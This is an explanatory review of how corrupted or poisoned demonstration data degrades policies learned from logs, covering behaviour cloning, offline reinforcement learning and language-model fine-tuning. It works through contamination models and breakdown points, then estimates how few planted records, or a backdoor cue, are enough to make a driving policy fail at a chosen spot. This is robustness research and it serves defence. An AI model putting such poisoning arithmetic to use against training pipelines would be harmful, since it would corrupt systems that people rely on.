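# How much corrupted demonstration data it takes to subvert a policy learned from logs

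## Policies learned from logs, and how corruption is counted

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It can be learned from a log, which is a fixed store of recorded behaviour, without further trial and error. Engineers do this where experimenting would be dangerous or expensive, as in driving, robotics and medicine. The log is the learner's only evidence about how to act, and some of it may be careless, wrong or planted by someone who wants the policy to fail. How much bad data it takes to ruin the policy depends on the learning method, where the bad data came from, and what counts as ruining it.

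A driving log might hold 1,000 recorded drives of 500 steps each, with one record per step, for 500,000 records in all. Each record, which much of the literature calls a transition, contains the state (the car's speed, its position in the lane, the distance to other vehicles), the action the driver took, a reward, and the next state. The reward is a number that scores the step, such as a small positive value for progress or a large negative value for a collision. The 500 records from one drive form a trajectory, and the sum of their rewards is the drive's return. The horizon, H, is the number of steps in an episode, here 500.

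A policy, written π, gives each available action a probability in each state. A policy's suboptimality is how much lower its expected return is than that of a reference policy, usually the best one. Most of the theory models the logged environment as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

### Copying the log or improving on it

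Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce the logged action in each logged state. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, write this as a maximum-likelihood problem, where the goal is to find the policy that minimises the average of −log π(a|s) over all N logged pairs of state s and action a. If the same state occurs ten times in the log, and the driver braked nine times and accelerated once, the best-fitting policy brakes there with probability 0.9. The calculation doesn't use rewards, so the result is the same even if the driver hit something after accelerating.

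The average is also sensitive to unusual records. A logged action to which the policy gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one with probability 0.001 adds about 6.9. A single unusual record can therefore count as much as 65 ordinary ones, which is why Liu and colleagues replace the plain average with a median of batch averages, called median-of-means.

Offline reinforcement learning also uses the logged rewards, and aims to do better than the drivers did. It relies mainly on value functions. V(s) is the expected sum of rewards from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the first action is a. They obey the Bellman equation, Q(s, a) = E[r + V(s′)], where r is the reward and s′ the next state, so an algorithm can estimate values backwards from the last step. It estimates the last step's values from the rewards alone, and each earlier step's values from the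 reward plus the estimated value of the next state. In each state it chooses the action with the highest estimate, so it can combine the good start of one drive with the good end of another. But it is also vulnerable to false rewards and false next states, which do no harm to a method that only copies actions. Here, the error enters one value estimate and then every estimate for an earlier step that builds on it.

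Even a clean log omits some states and actions. If no driver in the log ever overtook on the hard shoulder, the estimated value of doing so is an extrapolation, and a rule that always picks the highest estimate will favour extrapolations that are too high. Coverage is how well the log represents the states and actions that a given policy would visit. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) distinguish a demanding form of coverage, in which the log covers every kind of state and action, from a partial form, in which it need only cover the policy used for comparison.

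Partial coverage is often enough if the learner is pessimistic. A pessimistic learner lowers its estimate of an action's value in proportion to how uncertain that estimate is, given the log. The policy will then choose an action that nobody tried only if its estimated value was very high before the reduction.

Pessimism is one form of conservatism, a broader family of rules that keep a learned policy close to the logged behaviour. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) sort existing algorithms into those that constrain the policy directly and those that penalise the values of unfamiliar actions. They warn that keeping a policy close to its data can do harm when the data are corrupt.

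### Ways of counting bad data

The simplest model of corruption comes from statistics and is named after Peter Huber. Each record comes from the genuine distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution Z with probability ε, called the contamination share, so the log follows the mixture (1 − ε)P + εZ. At ε = 1%, the driving log would contain about 5,000 bad records, give or take about 70. Z can be any distribution, but which genuine records it replaces is random.

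Zhang and colleagues assume a stronger adversary, who inspects the finished log and then replaces any εN of its N records with arbitrary ones. Liu and colleagues assume the same adversary for demonstrations and require ε to be below one half.

The difference matters most for rare situations. Suppose 4,000 of the 500,000 records show a driver braking for a pedestrian. Under Huber's mixture at 1%, roughly 3,960 of them survive whatever Z is, although Z may add up to 5,000 false ones. An adversary who can inspect the log can replace 5,000 records, enough to erase all 4,000. In both cases, corruption that affects a small share of the log can affect a large share of its records of one situation. Zhang and colleagues use this concentration to derive their lower bound on the unavoidable loss.

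Careless errors fall between the two models. Liu and colleagues note that experts make mistakes by accident or because a case is hard, such as a difficult diagnosis, and that a recording system may spoil a good demonstration. Errors caused by difficulty cluster in the difficult states, where the log may already have few examples. Random errors such as sensor noise can occur anywhere, and they tend to cancel when the learner averages if they have no consistent direction. An adversary places hostile errors, or poisoning, where they are expected to do the most damage.

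Two early experiments give an idea of how much the kind of error matters. In 2023, Yang and colleagues added random noise, on a scale of one standard deviation, to 30% of the records in their test logs, and behaviour cloning lost 0.4% of its performance on average. In 2022, Liu and colleagues corrupted up to 20% of the demonstrations for a simulated hopping robot, allowing arbitrary outliers, and the performance of plain behaviour cloning dropped drastically. The experiments used different logs, so their figures are not directly comparable. Yang and colleagues also caution that behaviour cloning, though stable under their noise, gives up performance by ignoring future returns. Still, a method's tolerance of random noise is poor evidence that it will tolerate worse corruption.

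The size of the errors matters too. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) multiplied its random reward errors by 30, because offline algorithms tend to be robust to small errors but fail under large ones. The share of corrupted records does not reflect this difference, since it counts each wrong reward as one bad record regardless of the size of the error.

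Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, measure corruption by adding up the sizes of the errors. For each recorded state and action, they take the absolute difference between the true and corrupted expected values of the reward plus whatever follows. The sum of these differences over all n episodes and H steps is the cumulative corruption, ζ. They scale rewards so that a whole episode returns at most 1. On that scale, in a log of 500,000 records, ζ is 50 whether 5,000 rewards (1%) are each off by 0.01 or 50 rewards (0.01%) are each off by 1. To compare their results with those of Zhang and colleagues, they convert ζ to a contamination share using ε = ζ/(nH), which treats every bad record as wrong by a full unit.

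Papers define ζ differently. Yang and colleagues use it for a sum that also includes corrupted states and actions, which contribute through the logarithm of how much they distort action frequencies. They describe as mild the assumption that ζ grows more slowly than the number of records. That is reasonable for a fixed batch of errors in a growing log, but it excludes much of the problem for someone asking what share of records is corrupted. If 1% of records always carry errors of a given size, ζ grows in proportion to the number of records and the assumption fails.

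Corruption can also be counted in records or in larger units, and the choice depends partly on when the corruption happens. An adversary who edits a finished log changes only the records they touch, but one who interferes during collection can affect later records too. For instance, a false navigation instruction at step 100 also changes where the car goes for the remaining 400 steps. Ye and colleagues study interference during collection, and measure the gap in expected values because it is hard to tell which later differences the adversary caused. *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) counts changed transitions for edits after collection and, separately, changed trajectories for interference during it. Both counts include additions, deletions and alterations.

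The share of trajectories corrupted can differ greatly from the share of records corrupted in the same log. In a log of 1,000 drives with 500 records each, corrupting ten whole drives affects 1% of both. Altering one record in every drive affects only 0.2% of the records but all of the trajectories.

Sometimes the natural unit for counting corruption is the contributor. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, consider a group of data providers, a fraction α of whom may send anything they like and may collude. ("Byzantine" is the computing term for participants who can misbehave arbitrarily.) If 20 cars supply 50 drives each and two of the cars are hostile, α is 10%, and so is the share of drives that come from hostile cars.

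Knowing which car sent which record helps the learner a good deal. Averages from honest cars agree more closely as each car supplies more data, so a false average stands out unless it is close to them. When all contributors send n values each, the estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, even though the contamination share α stays the same. Without the labels, some error would remain no matter how much data was added at the same contamination share. If contributors send very unequal amounts of data, a hostile one could claim a huge quantity. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues therefore caps the weight of the largest batches, which wastes some honest data.

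Percentages in experimental papers also need careful reading, because the stated rate can be lower than the share of records corrupted. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024) describes a mixed test in which the experimenters corrupt the states in c% of the records, then pick a new c% for the actions, another for the rewards and another for the next states. If the picks are independent, about 34% of the records contain at least one corrupted element at c = 10, and about 76% do at c = 30. Notation can also mislead, because *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* uses c for the share of corrupted items and ε, the usual symbol for that share, for the size of the disturbance.

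### The breakdown point

Statisticians use the breakdown point as a standard measure of how much bad data an estimator can tolerate. Hampel (1971) defined it for sequences of estimators in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*. A simpler version for finite samples is the smallest fraction of the data whose replacement can move the estimate arbitrarily far. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) traces this version to Donoho (1982) and to Donoho and Huber (1983).

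The stopping distances 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 metres have a mean and a median of 12. Replacing the 14 with 1,000 raises the mean to 209.2 but leaves the median at 12. A single false value, if large enough, can raise the mean by any amount, however many genuine values there are. The median stays within the range of the genuine values when two of the five are replaced, but replacing three can move it by any amount.

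The median of n values breaks once ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋ of them are bad, where the brackets mean rounding down. For five values, that is three fifths of them. Loh (2023), in the lecture slides *Robust statistics*, uses the other common convention and reports the largest share of bad values an estimate survives, which here is two fifths. In large samples, both conventions give zero for the mean and one half for the median.

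One half is also the upper limit for any estimator whose result shifts by the same amount as its data. Suppose half of the values lie near 0 and the other half near 1,000,000. The original values could all have been near 0, with half moved up, or all near 1,000,000, with half moved down, and there is no way to tell which from the values alone. Chen and colleagues reach the same limit for their estimator of a mean, but they count contributors instead of values.

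Both estimators have counterparts in behaviour cloning. If the policy models steering in a given state as a bell curve of fixed width, the maximum-likelihood fit is centred on the mean of the logged steering angles. A single extreme angle can shift that mean, within the limits of the steering wheel. If the policy instead chooses between braking and accelerating by taking whichever is more frequent in the logs for that state, the choice flips only when false records outnumber true ones.

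The definition is hard to apply to policies, as the steering wheel example shows. A distance in metres can be arbitrarily large, but a return usually has a lowest possible value. One statistician observed that clipping any estimator to a wide range makes it formally unbreakable, but that this violates the spirit of the idea. For a policy, it is sensible to measure the smallest share of contaminated data that can push its performance to the worst possible value. Hampel was relaxed about such adjustments, writing that "different needs require different definitions".

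A high breakdown point also doesn't guarantee a small error. Replacing the 10 and the 11 in the example with 1,000 each moves the median from 12 to 14, which is an error but not a breakdown. Loh calls the breakdown point "a very rough notion". A policy may drive too badly to be useful without ever reaching its worst value.

### Three meanings of subversion

The breakdown point also measures only one way in which bad data can subvert a policy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies data poisoning by its aim. Availability attacks degrade a model on all inputs, making it unusable. Targeted attacks change its output on a few chosen inputs. Backdoor attacks implant behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present.

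An availability attack on a driving policy learned from logs makes the policy's return collapse, and the car drives badly everywhere. A targeted attack makes the car do something the attacker chose, such as failing to give way at one junction. NIST's definition of targeted attacks concerns a few selected inputs, but the category is wider here because attackers sometimes try to impose a complete plan of behaviour on a policy. After a backdoor attack, the car drives well until a particular cue comes into view.

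Ordinary testing catches some attacks much more reliably than others. NIST notes that availability attacks usually show up in standard performance measures. A failure at one junction barely changes the average return over 1,000 test drives, and a backdoor whose cue never occurs in testing does not change it at all. An attacker can control such a policy even when it is far from its breakdown point.

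The amount of corrupted data needed varies just as widely. According to NIST, an attacker who only falsifies labels may need to corrupt a large percentage of the training data to ruin a model, but only several samples to change its answer on a chosen input. In the driving log, suppose that the learner treats each state separately and takes the most frequent logged action, and that all the genuine drivers agree. To make the policy wrong everywhere, an adversary must replace more than half of the 500,000 records. If only 60 records come from the junction, replacing 31 of them, about 0.006% of the log, is enough to change what the car does there. The first attack takes about 8,000 times as many records as the second, though both figures are less exact for real learners, which generalise from one state to another. With a backdoor, the attacker can pick a cue that occurs in no genuine record,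 so the planted records don't have to outnumber genuine ones.

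## How bad demonstrations spread through a policy that copies them

The harm a given share of bad records does to a cloned policy depends first on how the policy chooses actions from the frequencies it has learned.

### Sampling an action at every step

Suppose that a share ε of the records in every state show a swerve and the rest show the right action. The maximum-likelihood fit then gives swerving a probability of ε in every state. If the policy draws each action at random from the learned probabilities, the chance of at least one swerve in H steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^H. With ε at 1%, that is 63% over 100 steps and 99.3% over the 500 steps of a drive in the example log. Keeping the chance down to 5% over 500 steps would require an ε of about 0.01%, or some 50 bad records in 500,000.

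The outcome is very different if the bad records come as whole trajectories. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 drives are all swerves and the other 990 are flawless, so the share of bad records is still 1%. A policy that can tell which kind of drive it is continuing will swerve at the first step with probability 1%, and then keep swerving as the ten bad drivers did. If it starts well, it should not swerve later, because no drive in the log went from good to bad. About 1% of episodes go wrong, because the 1% chance of going bad in effect applies once per episode rather than at every step.

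This only works if the policy's input reveals what the policy has done so far. The input can include earlier actions, or the current state can reveal them, for instance if the bad drivers are always in the wrong lane. The learner must also be flexible enough to fit two kinds of driving and have enough bad drives to learn the difference. If the input contains only the current speed and position, and good and bad drivers pass through the same values, the policy learns a 1% chance of swerving in each state. The risk over 500 steps is then 99.3% again, although only ten drives in the log are bad.

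The policy averages five swerves per 500-step episode with or without memory. Without memory, it spreads them over nearly all its episodes, while with memory it swerves at all 500 steps of one episode in a hundred. Memory therefore helps greatly if a single swerve is fatal. If the car easily recovers from an isolated swerve, the policy without memory may do better, because it never spends a whole drive swerving.

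### Taking the most common action

A policy can instead take the most frequent logged action in each state. As in the junction example, if the genuine drivers agree, errors spread evenly across states have no effect until they make up half of the log, but errors concentrated in one state can change the policy's action there with far fewer records.

Suppose the approach to a level crossing takes up two steps of the average drive and 2,000 records in total, or 0.4% of the log. All the genuine drivers brake there. If an adversary changes 1,001 of these records, just over 0.2% of the log, to show acceleration, then most records of the approach show acceleration, and the policy accelerates at the crossing every time. If every drive includes the crossing and accelerating there is fatal, every drive fails.

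An adversary needs to corrupt fewer records where genuine drivers disagree. If 60% of the 2,000 genuine records at the crossing show braking and 40% show accelerating, changing 201 of the braking records, or 0.04% of the log, reverses the majority. An adversary who can add false records but can't alter genuine ones needs more. If all 2,000 genuine records agree, outnumbering them takes 2,001 additions, about 0.4% of the enlarged log.

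Even when the false records are concentrated, replacing a share ε of the log can make this policy wrong only in states that together account for at most 2ε of the log, if the genuine drivers agree. This is because each replacement shifts the balance between true and false records by at most two. A neural network would be less predictable, because genuine records from other crossings might outweigh the false ones, or the false ones might make the network wrong at those crossings too.

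### Fitting an average

When a policy fits steering angles by minimising the squared error, it outputs the mean of the angles recorded in each state, so a single outlier can shift its output considerably. Take a gentle bend with 100 records, of which 99 show the wheel turned by 2° and one shows it at full lock, 450°. The mean is 6.5°, more than three times the correct angle. The policy will probably never turn the wheel to full lock, but it will turn it too far every time it takes this bend. In general, if a share ε of the records have a false value A instead of the true value a, the fit moves away from a by ε(A − a).

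The damage can be worse if the policy also learns how much its actions should vary. In the same 100 records, the one bad record raises the standard deviation of a fitted bell curve to about 45°, so a policy that samples from this curve would steer almost at random.

Liu and colleagues restricted actions to between −1 and 1, which limited the harm any one false value could do. They set the corrupted actions to one limit or the other at random, or drew them uniformly from the whole range. Both kinds of false action average zero, so in a log with 20% of them, a squared-error fit would shrink every action by about a fifth. A larger log doesn't correct this bias. When they held the corrupted share at 15% and raised the number of records from 5,000 to 80,000, plain cloning still did not reach the expert's level, although their median-of-means version nearly did. They did not test for the shrinkage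 separately, so it may not be the whole explanation.

### How small errors grow

A slightly wrong action can take the car to a place that no logged driver visited, where the policy has nothing to copy and is more likely to go wrong again. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the classical bound on how these errors compound. If the policy departs from the expert at rate e in the states that the expert visits, and the loss at each step is at most 1, then the policy's total loss over an episode of H steps exceeds the expert's by at most H²e.

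*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains informally why the loss can grow with the square of the horizon H, the number of steps in an episode. If the policy errs with probability e at each step, its first error comes at step t with probability e(1 − e)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it loses the remaining H − t + 1 steps. With e at 0.1%, the expected loss is 4.9 steps in an episode of 100 and 18.8 steps in an episode of 200. Doubling the horizon therefore nearly quadruples the loss, although the loss can never exceed H.

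Errors do grow this fast in some problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. After a mistake, its predictions stay wrong until another mistake happens to correct them. At an error rate of 0.1%, it makes an average of 4.7 mistakes over 100 items, compared with 0.1 if it always received the correct previous item.

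The bound also gives a rough safety margin for the policy that takes the most common action. Ignoring sampling error, replacing a share ε of the records makes e at most 2ε, so the loss is at most 2εH². The bound therefore guarantees that the policy loses less than half of a 500-step episode only if ε is below 0.05%, or 250 records in 500,000. This is a worst case, and an adversary would have to find states as critical as the level crossing to cause it.

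Many errors are easier to recover from. Ross and colleagues show that if a wrong action adds at most u to the loss when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the total added loss is at most uH times the error rate. It therefore grows only in proportion to H if the expert could get back on course within a few steps. But this error rate is the rate in the states the learned policy visits, which can't be measured from a log of other people's drives. Their remedy, DAgger, is to let the policy drive and ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches, which isn't possible with only a fixed log.

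Errors can grow even faster when actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs problems with H steps in which, for a class of smooth policies, an early error grows in proportion to (17/16)^(H−2) until it reaches a ceiling. Over 100 steps, that factor is about 380. A biased steering fit is a natural source of such early errors. It is less clear how often real tasks behave like this. Liu and colleagues found that cloning from clean demonstrations reached expert level with very few records on their simulated robots, which they take as a sign that compounding may matter less there.

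The return lost through cloning need not grow with the square of the horizon. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with log loss, the −log π(a|s) that maximum likelihood minimises. They bound the probability that the learned policy and the expert disagree anywhere in an episode, whereas the older analysis counts wrong steps. If the two never disagree, they earn the same return, so the lost return is at most this probability times R, the largest possible return. The two pass through the same states until they first disagree, so a log of the expert's drives is enough to estimate the probability. Log loss suits this purpose because the log-probabilities of the steps add up to that of the whole trajectory.

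They show that if the expert always acts the same way in a given state, the loss is at most 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of trajectories and |Π| is the number of policies in the policy class, the set the learner can choose from. With 1,000 drives, a million candidate policies and δ at 5%, the bound is 14% of R, whether a drive lasts 50 steps or 5,000. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between the clone and the expert did not widen as the horizon grew.

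The result requires that the class contain the expert's policy and that the total return stay within R however long the episode. If each step can earn up to 1, R equals the horizon H, and the loss grows in proportion to H. The policy must also apply much the same rule at every step, as nearly all practical systems do. If it learns a separate rule for each step, the number of candidate policies grows so quickly with H that the bound gains another factor of H. The older work proved that no algorithm can avoid a loss that grows with the square of H in this setting.

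None of this makes cloning robust to bad data, because Foster and colleagues prove only that the clone will match whoever produced the log. If the demonstrators swerve in 1% of their steps, and the policy class contains a policy that does the same, a clone trained on enough data will match their return almost exactly, but it will also swerve at least once in about 63% of its 100-step episodes.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) studies whether a learner can recover the clean policy when the expert's actions are corrupted at a known rate η, with a known distribution of false actions. The learner adds the same noise to each candidate policy and picks the candidate that then fits the log best. With enough data, this recovers the clean policy, but the number of demonstrations required grows exponentially with the horizon H once η is well above 1/H. The paper proves that no method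 can avoid this in the worst case. Part of the reason is that long runs without a false action are rare. With 1% noise, only about seven in every 1,000 drives go 500 steps without one, so the log contains very little about situations that arise only after a flawless run.

### When no policy in the class fits the log

The horizon-free guarantee also fails under misspecification, when the class contains no policy that behaves like the source of the log. This can happen without any corruption. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can't recognise the hand gestures that human drivers respond to at intersections, so it can't copy their responses.

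Contaminated demonstrations can produce a log that no policy in the learner's class would reproduce. If ten drives in 1,000 are bad throughout and the policy has no memory, no setting of its parameters will reproduce 990 good drives and ten bad ones. The class may well contain the good driver's policy, but that policy did not produce the whole log.

In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) worked out how much error misspecification adds to behaviour cloning in general, including next-token prediction, the method by which language models learn to continue a text. They compare policies by the squared Hellinger distance between the trajectories they produce, which is 0 for identical behaviour and 2 for behaviour with nothing in common. Replacing a share ε of the trajectories moves the source of a log by at most 2 − 2√(1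 − ε), or roughly ε. A class that contains the good driver's policy therefore contains a policy within about ε of the contaminated source.

Cloning may not find the policy in its class that is closest to the demonstrator. Even with unlimited data, the learned policy's distance from the demonstrator can be larger than the closest policy's by a factor proportional to H·log W. Here H is the number of steps in an episode, and W is the largest ratio between the demonstrator's probability for an action and a candidate policy's probability for it. If some candidate gives probability zero to an action the demonstrator takes, the factor can be arbitrarily large.

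An example of theirs shows how this happens. In driving terms, with H at 100 and W at 10, imagine a log of 10,000 drives, of which 2,303 took place in rain and ten in fog. The drivers do everything right except in the ten foggy drives, where every action is wrong. The learner can choose between just two policies:

| | Rain (2,303 drives) | Fog (10 drives) | Total log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | always right | takes the logged wrong action with probability 10% at each step | 2,303 |
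| Policy B | wrong at the first step in 20% of drives | always takes the logged wrong action | 514 |

Both policies are right in all other weather. Policy A's loss comes entirely from the fog, where each drive adds 100 × log 10, or about 230. Policy B's comes from the rain, where each drive adds only log(5/4), or 0.22. Cloning therefore selects policy B, which goes wrong in about 4.7% of drives, compared with 0.1% for policy A. Rohatgi and colleagues treat the rare group as genuine behaviour, but the arithmetic is the same if someone planted it, in which case ten bad drives in 10,000 are enough to make the cloned policy go wrong in about 470 of every 10,000.

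A third policy that drove well in the rain and copied the foggy drives exactly would have had no loss and gone wrong only in the fog. More flexible policies can confine the damage in this way because they can fit bad demonstrations without doing worse elsewhere.

Another remedy is to limit how much any one trajectory can count. The ρ-estimator, a method from statistics, compares policies in pairs. Each trajectory adds a number between −1 and 1 to the comparison, however improbable that trajectory is under either policy. In the example, the ten foggy drives add at most 10 points for policy B. Each rainy drive adds 0.056 for policy A, for a total of 128, so the method chooses policy A. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance between the chosen policy and the source is within a constant factor of the best possible, whatever the horizon.

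The ρ-estimator is impractical for large policy classes because it has to find the policy that does best against its strongest rival, and each comparison multiplies ratios over all H steps. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that any method that trains by adding up a separate loss for each step has a factor of at least order H in the worst case. They show that no efficient algorithm can achieve a constant factor even for a simple family of sequence models, assuming that a standard problem in cryptography is hard. An efficient algorithm may still be able to achieve a factor such as √H. For sequences with two possible actions, they give an algorithm that handles K steps at a time and reduces the factor to H/K, but the data and computing time it needs rise steeply with K.

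Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe a tournament between policies that also avoids the extra growth with the horizon, but it requires enough knowledge of the environment to tell which states and actions each policy would lead to. They argue that a learner that is bound to make some mistakes has to interact with the environment to find out which ones are serious. A log of actions without rewards doesn't contain that information.

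The penalty also depends on how one measures distance. According to *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026), Xu and colleagues have since proved a constant factor for ordinary log loss when the measure is forward KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of a trajectory's probability under the source to its probability under the policy. The amount of data needed still depends on how large this ratio can get. In the driving example, policy A's divergence from the source is 0.23 and policy B's is 0.05, so cloning makes the right choice by this measure. But forward KL divergence gives the foggy drives the same very large weight that log loss does, so it is a poor guide for recovering the good driver's behaviour.

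The analogy between misspecification and contamination is imperfect in several ways. In the theory, a policy's error is measured against whatever produced the log, including the bad drives, so a policy that ignored every bad demonstration would count as slightly wrong. The theory also assumes that the trajectories are independent samples from one fixed policy acting in the real environment. An adversary can violate that assumption by editing a finished log after inspecting it, or by inserting next states that could never occur.

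The lower bound for all step-by-step methods is also weaker evidence about contamination than it looks. Rohatgi and colleagues prove it using a problem in which the best policy's distance from the source is only 2^(−H), which is less than one part in 10^30 for 100 steps. No real log has a contamination share that small, and Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether a similar result holds for larger distances. The fog example works at realistic shares, but only up to about 0.4% with these values of H and W.

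## How much low-quality data imitation tolerates in experiments

In theory, ten foggy drives in 10,000 can ruin a cloned policy, but only with an unlucky combination of bad drives and available policies. Most bad data comes from inexperienced robot operators, badly cut recordings and wrong answers in training sets, and isn't designed to produce that combination. Experimenters have measured how much such data harms the learned policy, in some cases by varying the proportion of bad data.

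### Robot operators of mixed skill

Robots often learn from logs of people steering them remotely. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) introduced robomimic, a benchmark with demonstrations from operators graded better, okay and worse. On a simple lifting task, policies trained on any mixture of two grades succeeded at least 99% of the time. On a harder task called Transport, policies trained only on the worse operators succeeded 3% or 4% of the time, depending on the training method. Adding the better operators' demonstrations raised this to 21% or 31%, but combining better and okay operators gave only 5% or 9%. Each figure averages only three training runs, but the grades seem to be a poor guide to how much a policy can learn from an operator.

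Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, used the same benchmark to measure how a policy's success rate depends on the share of its demonstrations that come from worse operators. They varied that share from zero to 100% and cloned policies from between 10 and 100 demonstrations. In a simulated task called Square, where the robot puts a square nut on a rod, a set of worse demonstrations had to be 1.55 times as large as a set of better ones to reach the same success rate. With 100 demonstrations, policies that copied the better operators succeeded in 55% of episodes, and those that copied the worse operators succeeded in 35%.

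Much of that gap came from slowness. The worse operators took almost twice as long per demonstration, the policies cloned from their data were slow too, and the benchmark counts any success after 25 seconds as a failure. When Guo and colleagues allowed 100 seconds, the success rates were 57% and 52%, and the ratio fell from 1.55 to 1.11. Extra time narrowed the gap less in a second task, moving a can between bins, where the ratio fell from 1.88 to 1.61.

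Mixing the two groups itself made the demonstrations less useful. If each demonstration had stayed as useful as it was among others of its kind, a half-and-half set for Square would have needed to be 1.22 times as large as an all-better set to match it. It actually needed to be about 13% larger than that, whatever the time limit. With 100 demonstrations and a 100-second limit, the half-and-half policies succeeded in 47% of episodes, compared with 52% for policies that copied only the worse operators.

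When half the demonstrations came from worse operators, those demonstrations supplied 66% of the training samples because they were longer. But the penalty was about the same when Guo and colleagues drew every demonstration equally often. Inconsistency between people is a more likely cause. Even among the better operators, policies trained on 40 demonstrations from one person did better than policies trained on 40 from two. In principle, a policy with memory can use earlier steps to identify which operator's behavior it is continuing, as in the example of the ten bad drives. These policies had memory, but the penalty remained.

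Demonstrations collected in different ways can also complement each other. *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) combined demonstrations recorded by guiding the arm by hand with ones recorded through virtual-reality controls. On two tasks, the best policies trained on both kinds beat those trained on one kind by 20% on average, and the mixed sets covered more varied states.

Errors that make the task fail do far more damage than slow or clumsy control of the robot. In *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026), a robot had to lift a bowl and carry it. In 64 of the 80 demonstrations, the gripper opened partway through the lift and dropped the bowl. A policy cloned from all 80 succeeded 3.3% of the time, while one cloned from only the 16 clean demonstrations succeeded 93.3% of the time. The experiment tested only 80% contamination, so it doesn't show at what lower share the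 policy starts to fail.

A flaw that affects few records can be just as harmful if it always comes at the same point. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) trained a diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise from a random guess, on recordings from a low-cost robot arm. The robot got started in only 4 of 110 episodes with untrimmed recordings, but in 135 of 150 after trimming. This is probably because the untrimmed recordings began with the arm standing still. Those records may be a small part of the log, but they dominate the starting position, and a policy that copies them there never reaches the rest of the task. The harmful records in the level crossing example are also concentrated at one point, but here nobody intended any harm.

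### Choosing which demonstrations to keep

Fixing a dataset by discarding its bad demonstrations requires some idea of how many there are. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* compared methods that score demonstrations by quality, keeping the 60 best-scoring of 80 for each method. Only 16 of the 80 were clean, so even perfect scoring would have kept 44 defective ones, or 73% of the new set.

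*CUPID* (2025) found that choosing demonstrations by some plausible measures of quality gave worse policies than choosing them at random. Its own method runs the trained policy and estimates how much each demonstration contributed to the policy's return. It does this with influence functions, which approximate the effect of giving a training example more or less weight. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) estimates each record's influence on how well the policy fits a small set of trusted demonstrations, and it filtered out failures. Both methods need more than the contaminated log, since *CUPID* requires trial runs and *Quality over Quantity* requires demonstrations known to be good.

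Selecting which data to train on can improve results greatly. In *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026), a real robot's success rate at opening a drawer rose from 15% when trained on all the data to 70% when trained on selected data, while three other selection methods reached between 27.5% and 45%. Each rate comes from only 20 to 40 trials. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) reports performance close to that of training on optimal demonstrations alone, even when every demonstrator was highly unskilled, but its method keeps learning online after training on the log.

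Selecting only high-quality data can also discard useful information. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) trained policies to cross a maze using some smooth trajectories and many jittery ones from an automatic route planner. Policies trained only on the smooth trajectories moved smoothly but often failed. Adding the jittery ones raised success to about 99%. The jittery trajectories showed good routes despite their poor motion. The paper's method uses them only for the coarse stages of generating an action, which made the motion twice as smooth as pooling all the data did.

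### Wrong answers in fine-tuning data

Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is behaviour cloning on text. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and each example response is a trajectory. Unlike a robot policy trained from scratch, the model usually gives good answers before fine-tuning, so wrong examples have to overcome its earlier training.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, in which between 10% and 90% of the answers were wrong. They tested obvious and subtle errors separately, except in code, where all the errors were obvious. A language model then graded the answers to about 100 new questions in each domain. With obvious errors, the numbers of answers graded poor or dangerous were:

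| Wrong examples in training | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4o without fine-tuning) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

The paper is inconsistent about the top half of this table. The abstract says that 10–25% wrong data dramatically degrades performance in the domain but not moral alignment. The results section calls both effects insignificant, while the conclusion describes a dramatic drop in both performance and safety at 10%. The counts support the results section, but they don't rule out a small effect. A model that fails 2% of the time would answer 100 questions without a failure about one time in eight.

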